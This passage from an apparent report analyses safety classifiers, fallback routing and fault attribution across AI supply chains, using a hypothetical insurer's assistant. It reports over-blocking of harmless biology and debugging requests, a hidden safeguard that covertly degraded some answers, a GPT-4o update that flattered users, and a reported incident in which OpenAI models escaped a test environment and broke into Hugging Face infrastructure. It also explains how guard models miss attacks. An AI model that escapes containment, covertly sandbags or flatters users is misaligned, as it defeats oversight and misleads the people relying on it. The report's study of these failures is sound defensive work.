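| Harmless requests flagged | 0.5% | 2% |
| Harmful requests missed per day | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | 4,995 | 19,980 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmless | 84% | 95% |

Most blocked requests are harmless under either version because harmless requests are far more common. Version 2 stops 40 more harmful requests a day and blocks 14,985 more harmless ones, about 375 for each additional harmful one. It is the better choice only if missing a harmful request does more than 375 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. If each wrongly blocked request leads to a $2 support call, the break-even point is about $750 of harm per missed request. An answer that helps someone build a weapon would far exceed that amount, while a rude joke would fall far below it.

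The ratio also depends on how common harmful requests are in a product's traffic. If only 100 requests in a million were harmful, version 2 would block about 3,750 harmless requests for each additional harmful request it caught, even with the same error rates.

False positives and misses harm different parties. When the classifier blocks a harmless question, the member doesn't get her answer, and the insurer pays for the support call and perhaps for a second model's reply. A miss can harm people outside the conversation, including some who aren't customers of anyone in the chain, and it can bring C bad publicity. Because C worries about that publicity and hardly notices false positives, it probably prefers version 2, though an integrator that competes on convenience may prefer version 1. Neither has to consult the outsiders a miss could harm.

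Wrongful blocks are also easier to notice than misses because people complain when they are wrongly blocked, so a lack of complaints is no evidence that the miss rate is low. Under version 1, the 50 missed requests are among 994,055 that pass, and a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 of these to find one.

An average can also hide a topic on which a classifier blocks nearly every harmless question. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 sent 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Anthropic's Fable 5 in its launch week. The classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 8 of the 15 on college medicine, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The tester is anonymous and the samples are tiny, but 15 blocks out of 15 is still strong evidence of a high block rate. A health insurer's questions are about the affected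 subjects, so it would learn almost nothing from a supplier's average false positive rate.

### Four parts to version

A block depends on the classifier, the policy text that defines what counts as harmful, the threshold and the fallback model. Each can change independently, so each needs its own version and a named owner. For the insurer's assistant, ownership might be divided like this.

| Part | Example of a change | Owner |
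|---|---|---|
| Classifier | C retrains it on new examples | Vendor C |
| Policy text | C adds drug doses to the forbidden topics | Vendor C, with the insurer approving exceptions |
| Threshold | Blocking starts at 0.6 instead of 0.8 | The insurer if C returns scores, otherwise C |
| Fallback model | Flagged requests go to a newer model | The insurer |

The insurer should record these versions as a set. A threshold of 0.8 is meaningful only for a particular version of the classifier, because the same text may score 0.7 on one version and 0.9 on the next.

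Unless the customer sets a fallback, a classifier refusal on Anthropic's API ends the request. The customer can ask for the default fallback, which lets Anthropic choose a model according to the type of request. Anthropic doesn't publish this routing for each model, and its recommendations can change. The customer can also name up to three fallback models, which is better for anyone who has tested a particular one.

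After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These responses carry no handoff marker, so a customer who counts only the markers will underestimate how often the second model answers. If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal. Only a classifier refusal triggers the fallback, so the customer needs a separate plan for outages of the main model.

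The insurer's design is flawed because its software sends requests to D's model when C's classifier flags them, as well as when the insurer's servers fail. Anthropic's fallback is defensible because the second model is less capable in the dangerous area. D's large hosted model may be more capable than the insurer's fine-tune, so sending it flagged requests makes sense only if D's safeguards are stronger. Otherwise, those requests should go to a person or be politely refused.

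The insurer should also count refusals by type. Anthropic says its classifiers mark a refusal as such, while a model that declines on its own does so in ordinary text. If members suddenly get more refusals from the model itself, retuning a classifier won't help.

### Claude Fable 5, from June to August 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). They diverted flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and went to a small group of vetted security organisations. A bill of materials that listed only the underlying model would have given both products the same entry.

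Fable 5 had another safeguard that users couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this safeguard weakened the model's answers to some requests about building cutting-edge AI models. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page system card (its safety report on the model) and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers, including some who usually side with the company, protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

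*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reason for hiding the safeguard. A visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce few false positives. That may well be true, and 0.03% of requests is only 300 in a million. But customers can log a visible block, test for it and complain about it. If the safeguard is hidden, they can't tell which weak answers are deliberate.

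On 12 June, after learning of a report that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government never published the order, the most likely legal basis for it is a 2018 export-control law, and its breadth is unprecedented. Anthropic maintained that the reported bypass was minor. Customers still lost the model three days after launch, and no continuity clause could have kept it running.

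The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, which let it release the model weeks earlier. It then rewrote the classifier's policy text, which it calls a constitution, to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on the text. In Anthropic's own tests, the update, announced on 7 August, cut the number of biology-related requests sent to a fallback model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and requests on those topics now went to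 a newer fallback model, Opus 5.

The announcement gives no miss rate. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If so, the classifier has become better at telling such research apart from harmless requests. But a company could also cut fallbacks by 85% just by raising the classifier's threshold, and a customer can't tell from the fallback figure alone which of these happened.

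The update also reached customers at different times. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the new classifier as live on the company's own platforms from 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. For a while, two customers using the same model could get different answers to the same question about lab results because they bought access from different companies. Cybersecurity requests still fell back to Opus 4.8. Between June and August, Fable 5 customers encountered at least three sets of classifiers and two fallback models under the same model name.

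### What the changes did to applications

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* is the best independent evidence on the July classifier. It compares the model before and after the suspension. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from a running system's logs and measurements, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on tasks that involved connecting systems fell by only two points. Fable 5 did about as well as before on professional-services tasks, solving 246 of 480 before the suspension and 243 after.

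Mercor blames the classifier, and the pattern of results fits that explanation. Debugging looks more like hunting for vulnerabilities than most office work does, and Opus 4.8, which took over the blocked requests, scored only 45.3% on the whole benchmark. A count of the fallbacks in each run would strengthen the case. An integrator could miss such a change by testing on the wrong tasks. A consultancy that reran its evaluation in July would have found no change, while a company with a debugging tool would have seen its successes fall by more than a quarter.

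Whether the customer had set up a fallback mattered even more. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when they counted as failures. Across all of Vals AI's tests, the difference was only 0.22 points, because few of the tests cover the sensitive subjects.

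Published fallback rates for the model range from 2% to 36%, and they measure different things. Artificial Analysis (2026), an AI benchmarking firm, tested the model at launch on a ten-part index that includes many science questions, and later tested its successor, Fable 5.1.

| Source | What it counted | Share blocked or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | User sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, June | Tasks across its whole index | About 8% |
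| Artificial Analysis, June | Questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test | 9% |
| Artificial Analysis, June | Realistic work tasks | 2% |
| *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, June | Long tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| seconds0, June | 120 exam questions | 36% |
| Artificial Analysis, September | Output tokens, Fable 5.1 | About 4% |

The 8% reported in June is a share of tasks and the 4% reported in September is a share of tokens, and the model and its classifiers changed in between, so the two figures don't show that the rate halved. The 85% reported in August is a relative reduction in one category, biology. If biology caused half of an application's fallbacks, the total would fall by about 43%, but the total for a coding tool would barely change. An integrator has to measure the rate on its own traffic, and measure it again whenever the supplier announces a new classifier.

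### Perspective API

Fable 5's customers could read announcements of most of these changes, but Perspective API often changed without any announcement to its users. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the service in 2017 to score comments for *toxicity*, which it defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. It was free and fast, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day for newspapers, comment platforms and researchers.

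Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time because slurs and coded language change. But users couldn't choose a fixed version, and Jigsaw said it couldn't announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by using the service to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used dataset that its makers had scored before September 2020. Although the text had not changed, the number of prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676 by February 2023.

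Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the answers of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for only about six months. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models to a different rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Another, text-davinci-002, dropped three places because other models passed it, though its own score hadn't changed. HELM had scored each model only once, when it joined the benchmark, so the older models' scores came from a stricter version of the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues work for Cohere, an AI developer whose models ranked near the top both before and after the rescoring, so self-interest doesn't explain the finding.

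Their remedy would suit any company that relies on a hosted classifier. They keep a control set of texts with saved scores and send it through the service every time they add a model to the benchmark. If the new scores differ from the saved ones, somebody has changed the classifier and the old results need rescoring. The insurer can do the same with C's classifier every night for a few cents, if C returns scores and not just verdicts.

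*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter language models' training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 were critiques. Using Perspective for both filtering and evaluation is a problem. It flagged African-American English too often, so a developer who filtered with it removed too much of that dialect from the training data. If the developer then used Perspective to evaluate the finished model, the test couldn't reveal the gap, because it repeated the filter's mistake.

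Many studies also converted the score to a yes or no without reporting the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw scaled the scores to a collection that was half toxic, unlike real discussions. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of comments with that score are toxic. Their paper is a polemic as well as a survey, and they concede that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its closed competitors may be worse.

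The service will stop on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration. Anyone still using it has until then to score a sample of their own labelled comments and save the results. Without those scores, a newspaper that blocks comments scoring above 0.8 can't work out which threshold on another tool would block roughly the same comments.

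None of the replacements that Hartmann and colleagues examined offers both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service, also free, runs under a single alias, "omni-moderation-latest". Open-weight guard models such as Llama Guard avoid sudden withdrawal, because the user holds a copy. But they take their policy text as a prompt, so editing a sentence of it changes the classifier but not the hash of the model file.

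### When the same guard gives a different verdict

A classifier's verdict can change even when nobody has changed the classifier. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Many applications attach documents this way, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The passages don't make a harmful request any safer, so the verdict should stay the same.

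Adding passages to the guards' input changed their verdicts on requests in 10.9% of cases on average, from about 3% for the steadiest guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. About 72% of the changes were for the worse, meaning the guard caught the request alone but missed it with the passages. When the guards judged answers instead of requests, adding the passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts. In a manual check of 150 of those changes, 64% were for the worse. Adding a single passage caused most of the damage. Asking the guards to reason harder, or warning them about the extra text, helped only slightly.

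The ranking of the guards also depended on whether they were judging requests or answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest on requests but the least steady on answers. Among the three Llama Guards, Llama Guard 4 was the worst at judging requests and the best at judging answers. A good result for an input classifier is therefore no reason to use the same model on outputs. The main model matters too. Verma and colleagues found that RAIL Guard worked better on some models than on others.

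The insurer's software attaches the member's plan document and recent claims to every question before C's classifier checks it. If C tested its classifier on questions without attached documents, its published error rates don't apply. The study used Wikipedia passages and openly harmful requests, so its percentages won't apply to insurance documents, but the insurer can run the same comparison in an afternoon. Checking the question alone would be unsafe because a document can contain a harmful instruction. If the documents change many verdicts, the insurer could score each question with and without them and block it if either score is too high. This would catch more harmful requests but also produce more false positives.

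### Whether the guard fails independently

People add a classifier on the assumption that it will catch what the main model lets through. Suppose the insurer's model answers 100 of 1,000 harmful requests that it should refuse, and C's classifier misses 50 of the same 1,000. If the two fail independently, only 5 requests get past both. If the classifier's misses all fall among the 100 that the model answers, 50 get past both, even though the separate error rates are the same.

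A safety classifier and the model it checks will probably miss some of the same harms. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that a guard should share no weights or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. They admit this is hard to arrange, since models from different companies may have learned from the same data or passed through the same tests. Neither model would then have learned about a kind of harm that is missing from the shared data. Their position paper is about robots and contains no measurements, so it gives a reason to expect some overlap but no estimate of how much.

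The insurer still doesn't know the parent of C's classifier, but even if it differed from the main model's parent, that wouldn't prove that the classifier and main model fail independently. Counting joint failures is more reliable. The insurer runs its harmful test cases through the main model with the classifier switched off, scores the same cases with the classifier, and counts how many get past both. In the example above, 5 joint failures would be reassuring, while 30 would mean that the classifier adds much less protection than its 95% catch rate suggests. The insurer should also avoid grading these tests with C's classifier, for the same reason that Perspective was a poor tool for grading models whose training data it had filtered.

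### A checklist for changing a classifier

Before C's new version goes live in the assistant, the insurer can work through the following steps.

1. **Record the whole set.** Write down the old and new versions of the classifier, policy text, threshold and fallback model, and who approved each. If C can change them one at a time, ask it to.
2. **Collect cases near the boundary.** Start with the harmful requests and the sensitive but harmless questions from the existing test plan, and add more on the topics that members ask about most.
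3. **Test in the real format.** Run both versions with the plan documents attached, and test requests and answers separately.
4. **Choose the threshold afresh.** Compare misses and false positives for each topic and language, decide how many harmless blocks one extra catch is worth, and have someone who answers for complaints sign the decision.
5. **Count joint failures** with the current main model, and repeat the count whenever either of them changes.
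6. **Run the new version silently** beside the old one on live traffic, and read the requests on which they disagree.
7. **Test what happens after a block.** Check that the software recognises a refusal, removes partial text, copes with an overloaded fallback model and records which model answered each later message.
8. **Release in steps**, as for a new model version. Tell the call centre, and fix in advance the rise in blocks on any one topic that would bring back the old set.

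The sixth step shows which members the new version will inconvenience, but evidence about misses has to come from the test cases. In the earlier example, if version 2 flags everything that version 1 flags, only about one in 376 of its additional blocks is a harmful request. A reviewer who reads 200 of them will more likely than not find no harmful requests.

If C makes an urgent fix without notice, the insurer should accept the change and run the second to fifth steps within the week. It should also have staff ready to answer questions that the new version blocks, because a member asking about her insulin can't wait for the next retraining.

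## Finding which component caused a failure

Suppose the insurer adopts version 6.1 of B's fine-tune and C's new classifier in the same week of October. It tested each with the old version of the other, and both passed. In November, more members complain that the assistant wrongly told them a prescription needed no prior approval. B points out that C has changed its classifier, and C replies that a classifier doesn't write answers. To find out who is right, the insurer's engineers restore the old components, first one at a time and then together, and measure how often the assistant still fails.

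### Preserving the record

Before they change anything, the engineers copy the logs of the affected conversations and the settings of the running system, and ask C and D to keep their own records. This should take an hour or two. The insurer can then switch members back to the old components and investigate the failure using a copy of the new ones.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines a log as any record generated when someone uses an AI system, which is too broad to help an engineer decide what to store. To find which component caused a failure, an engineer needs a log of the following for each request.

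| Logged item | What the engineers can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the fine-tune, adapter and standing instructions | Rebuild the system that gave the answer |
| The full input, including the plan document and claims | Ask the same question again |
| Text-generation settings | Reproduce the same degree of randomness |
| The main model's draft, even if the classifier blocked it | Tell whether the main model or its replacement was wrong |
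| Classifier version, score, threshold and verdict | Tell a stricter classifier from a change in the text it judged |
| Any fallback, and the model that answered | Separate D's errors from B's |
| The time, and a request number that C and D also record | Match the insurer's log with the suppliers' logs |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends separate logs for each component, including classifiers, and a change log for every new model version. Developers are probably more likely to discard the blocked draft than any other record, because the member never saw it.

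If the insurer didn't log something, its suppliers may not have kept it either. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. A health insurer has good privacy reasons to want such an agreement. Even without one, a member's bill can easily take more than 30 days to arrive, and the records may have been deleted by then.

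The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require logs to be kept for at least six months. Drawing on 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues object in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that the rules don't specify fields for things like tool calls, and that a slow attack may be discovered only after six months. They also distinguish a record good enough to reproduce an incident from one that would stand up as evidence in court. The insurer can make its copied logs stronger evidence by hashing them and sending the hash to B and C the same day, so that they could detect any later edit.

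### Reproducing the failure

The engineers rebuild the October system on a test server and send it the logged requests. They send each request many times because, as in the tests before an upgrade, one correct answer proves little.

Sometimes tests fail to reproduce a real fault. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one general decline, and at first neither the staff's own use nor the company's tests reproduced it. The 26 March change contained a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside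 the company, made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

The April change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found its effect by removing lines from the standing instructions and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The insurer can test its own instructions the same way, and it should use the exact release that members used.

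With hosted services, the engineers can't restore the hidden instructions or hardware that D was using on a given day, or rerun a version that its supplier has withdrawn. But they can send the logged draft straight to C's classifier instead of generating a new one, which removes the main model's randomness from the test.

### Restoring the old components

The engineers write 1,000 questions modelled on the complaints and run them through all four combinations of old and new components. These are the shares of wrong answers, using invented figures.

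| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old fine-tune | 1% | 2% |
| New fine-tune | 4% | 12% |

Restoring the old fine-tune alone cuts failures from 12% to 2%, a drop of 10 points. Restoring the old classifier alone cuts them to 4%, a drop of 8. These add up to 18 points, though failures rose by only 11 in the first place, because some of the failures need both new components and disappear when either one goes. The calculation is the same as for two adapters:

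$$I = 12 - 4 - 2 + 1 = 7$$

Of the 11 points, 7 arise only from the combination. A team that stopped after its first swap would have blamed whichever component it restored.

The logs explain how this happens. B's new fine-tune likes to add dosage details to its answers, and C's new classifier flags text about doses. It diverts 20% of the new fine-tune's answers to D's backup model, but only about 2% of the old one's. D's model lacks the insurer's adapter and gets 44% of these questions wrong. With both new components, the failure rate is therefore

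$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 44\% = 12\%$$

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have caused the problem when combined.

The number of questions matters more for an interaction than for a single comparison, because the errors of four measurements add up. With 1,000 independent questions per combination, the 7-point interaction has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. With 100 questions, the margin would be about 8 points, so the engineers couldn't rule out that there was no interaction.

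The number of combinations also doubles with every component that changed. Seven changed parts would make 128 combinations, or 128,000 answers, so it is better to restore the parts one at a time, see which swaps affect the result, and test combinations of only those. Some parts can't be swapped separately. The insurer trained a new adapter for version 6.1, and the old fine-tune needs the old adapter, so "the fine-tune" in the table means both. Running the two fine-tunes without adapters, as in the tests before release, would help separate the effects of B's work from the insurer's.

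If C has already withdrawn its old classifier, the engineers can't fill in the left-hand column of the table. They can instead switch off the current classifier on the test server. That would show how often the fine-tune itself is wrong, but not which answers the old classifier would have diverted.

### Splitting the eleven points

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives a single number for each supplier's contribution. To calculate it, investigators add the components one at a time, record how much each changes the result, and average each component's changes over every possible order.

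| Order | Added by the fine-tune | Added by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune first | 4 − 1 = 3 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Classifier first | 12 − 2 = 10 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The shares add up to 11, and neither depends on which component the insurer installed first. But the rule reaches 6.5 and 4.5 by giving each component half of the 7 shared points, and the experiment doesn't show that an equal split is right. B could truthfully say that its fine-tune added 3 points to the system it was designed for, and C that its classifier added 1, leaving 7 points assigned to neither.

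The split also covers only the components the engineers swapped. It assigns no share to the rule in the insurer's own software that sends flagged questions to D's model, because that rule was the same in all four runs. If flagged questions had gone to staff who answered them correctly, the failure rate with both new components would have been about 3%. On those figures, the insurer's routing caused more failures than either supplier's update.

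The points also don't show who broke a promise. C may have announced the change early enough and built exactly the stricter classifier its contract required. B may have known that its new version talked about doses and told nobody. The insurer never tested the two together. A component can contribute most of a failure even though its supplier did nothing wrong, so a contract that divided compensation by Shapley value would base it on a precise measure of contribution when it should depend on fault.

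### Tracing a fault to a stage of training

Swapping shows that B's fine-tune contributed to the failure, but not which part of the training did. Suppose B trained the model first on billing questions, then on drug information, then on refusals. B could retrain it without the drug stage and compare the two models, but retraining to test every suspected cause gets expensive.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the result of that comparison without retraining. They define a stage's effect on some measure of performance γ as

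$$\tau = \gamma(\theta_{\text{final}}) - \gamma(\theta_{\text{without stage}})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. The final weights are known. To estimate the others, the method takes the change that each training step made and works out how much of it survived the later steps. For a single weight, ignoring refinements such as momentum, a difference w after step k becomes roughly

$$w_{k+1} = (1 - \eta h_k)\,w_k$$

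after the next step, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the training error. With η = 0.1 and h = 2, each step keeps 80% of the difference, so about 11% is left after ten steps. The method does this for all the weights together, adds up the surviving changes from the stage, and calculates how they affect performance. Developers can reuse most of the work for any new test question.

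In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed every image of the digit 4 from a set of handwritten digits, then put one back at a known step. The method gave that step a high positive score for recognising 4s and gave negative scores to steps with mislabelled images. The researchers then retrained models with a stage left out and compared the actual effects with the method's estimates. The correlation averaged 0.95 for digits. For three-stage training on other data, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 for toxic comments, 0.74 to 0.98 for chest X-rays and 0.55 to 0.84 for photographs of faces.

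The comments experiment is closest to B's problem. A Gemma-3 language model had learned to associate toxicity with mentions of race, gender or religion. The researchers divided its fine-tuning into ten stages and estimated which three contributed most to the association. Retraining without those three stages weakened the association.

These are good results for small models, but a high correlation shows only that the estimates rise and fall with the real effects. The estimates could still be too large or too small. The method adds up the effects of single steps, so it can't detect harm that two stages cause only in combination. Its errors can also grow exponentially with the number of later steps, which makes the effects of early training the hardest to estimate. The researchers had trouble using the method to identify poisoned images when they scattered the images evenly through the training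 data. It is not yet known whether the method can work on very large models.

Access is the bigger obstacle for the insurer. The method requires a record of the weights throughout training, the optimiser's internal state (such as momentum) and the training settings. B could record these for its own fine-tuning and lab A for the base model, but neither could run the calculation across both. The insurer could run it only on its own adapter. A contract could require B to save checkpoints and use them if a dispute arises. Zhang and colleagues suggest reconstructing the missing steps from major checkpoints but haven't tested how well that works.

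### Following effects across components

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that most evaluations are poorly suited to finding faults like the insurer's. Tests of a model leave out the components around it. Tests of a finished application may detect a failure, but they treat the application as a closed box, so they often can't show where the failure began. Neumann and Singh want auditors to follow the *cascade*, the way each component's output changes what the next one does.

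One example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a crisis response. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, even though every component may have done more or less what its maker intended.

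The example is imaginary, and the paper contains no measurements of how often such cascades cause harm. The argument is still sound, because in the insurer's table two components that added 3 points and 1 point separately added 11 together. Neumann and Singh also point out that several components may look like one from outside. If C changed its policy text along with its classifier, the insurer would count the two changes as one when swapping components.

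Asking each supplier to explain its own component is a poor substitute for testing the whole system, because errors in the explanations compound. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a hiring tool built on other companies' models. Each company reports how strongly its model's output responds to small changes in the input, and the last company multiplies these figures to explain the final decision. If three companies each overstate their figure by 10%, the result is 33% too high. With six companies, it is 77% too high.

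The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks, the combined explanation also got worse as more models fed into each step. To reverse the decision, rejected applicants who followed it would have had to change more about themselves than applicants with an accurate explanation. The insurer faces the same underlying problem, because each company relies on a report about something it can't inspect. The paper's rate of decay doesn't apply to the insurer's case, though, since the data were artificial and an engineer's account of a classifier update isn't a table of slopes. The insurer should ask B and C for test results and access to both versions, and rely less on their summaries.

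A second case study in the same paper shows that a fine-tune can undo a fairness constraint built in by the base model's developer, but the constraint still limits how well the fine-tune can meet its intended objectives. An upstream choice can therefore contribute to a downstream fault even when the fine-tune shows no trace of that choice, which makes the cause harder to find.

### Who should investigate

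For ordinary failures, the insurer should lead the investigation because it holds the conversations, runs the main model, can swap components and owes the member an explanation. B and C should then use the insurer's test cases to look for the cause inside their own parts. The insurer's routing rule could also have caused the failure, so the insurer should let both suppliers rerun the four combinations, with members' details removed.

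If someone has been seriously hurt, or if the suppliers dispute the results, an outside investigator is better. The investigator can sign confidentiality agreements with every party and see records that the parties won't show one another. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers prepare for an investigation by setting up secure access to the model version and software involved, on their own premises if necessary.

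A prominent precedent dates from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood Research says that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims wasn't part of their task. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data.

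That investigation depended on OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI held most of the evidence about its own models. In the insurer's chain, an investigator would need consent from four companies, and lab A has no contract with the insurer that could require it to consent. The insurer can at least write a duty to cooperate into its contracts with B, C and D.

### What each party must report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to national authorities, but EU law doesn't require any single organisation to report on the whole supply chain. Deadlines for reporting run from two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Running a full set of component swaps to find the cause could take longer, but the Act allows an incomplete first report.

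Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it covers few systems until the rules for the listed high-risk uses start in December 2027. Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which gives providers one less reason to withhold reports.

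| Party | What it must report in the EU | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Serious incidents, if the assistant is high-risk | National authority |
| Vendors B and C | Nothing, as mere component suppliers | Nobody, though they may have to help the insurer comply |
| Lab A and provider D | Serious incidents, if their model has systemic risk | AI Office |

A company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. If D sold a finished assistant and the insurer built a similar one on D's model, the two companies could therefore report the same fault to different authorities.

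OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. By November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Wrong answers about prescriptions would probably trigger none of these duties. The assistant is probably not high-risk, and an unexpected bill is hardly a serious incident, let alone a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Unless the insurer shares its results, B's and C's other customers may never learn that the two products fail when used together.

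## Who is liable when an inherited defect causes harm

The insurer's tests can show how much each component contributed to its wrong answers, but not who must pay for the harm. An injured member can sometimes sue a supplier she has never dealt with, and she can often make the insurer pay for a defect it did not cause and could not have repaired.

### Unpaid bills and injuries

The member with the $1,900 bill has no claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), because it doesn't cover pure financial loss by itself. It allows compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. Breaches of privacy and discrimination don't qualify on their own either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents, so that a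 company selling one under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

American product liability law generally excludes purely financial loss as well. The member would have to rely on her policy, insurance regulation or a claim that the insurer misled her. Companies can't easily blame the software in such a case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

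Product liability becomes important when a wrong answer injures somebody.

### The new European rules

The directive covers products that go on sale or into use in the EU after 9 December 2026. Its 1985 predecessor still governs older products. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules. The directive's text supports this only for updates that amount to a substantial modification, so a routine correction to the insurer's current assistant shouldn't bring it under the new rules.

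Liability is strict, which means the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Software is a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on a system someone else made. The insurer would therefore be the assistant's manufacturer even though lab A and vendor B did most of the training.

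Information, however, is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't defective merely because it had printed a dangerous health tip. The insurer could argue that a wrong answer doesn't make its assistant defective either. But the new directive's preamble recognises that software can cause damage when it runs, and keeps manufacturers liable if they design products that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour. The assistant also differs from a newspaper because it reads the member's own plan and claims. The member probably has the better argument, but courts haven't yet had a chance to decide.

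A component is any item, physical or not, that is built into a product or connected to it. Base models, fine-tunes and adapters should all qualify. So should C's hosted classifier, because the directive includes digital services that a product needs for one of its functions. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the injured person can sue the makers of both.

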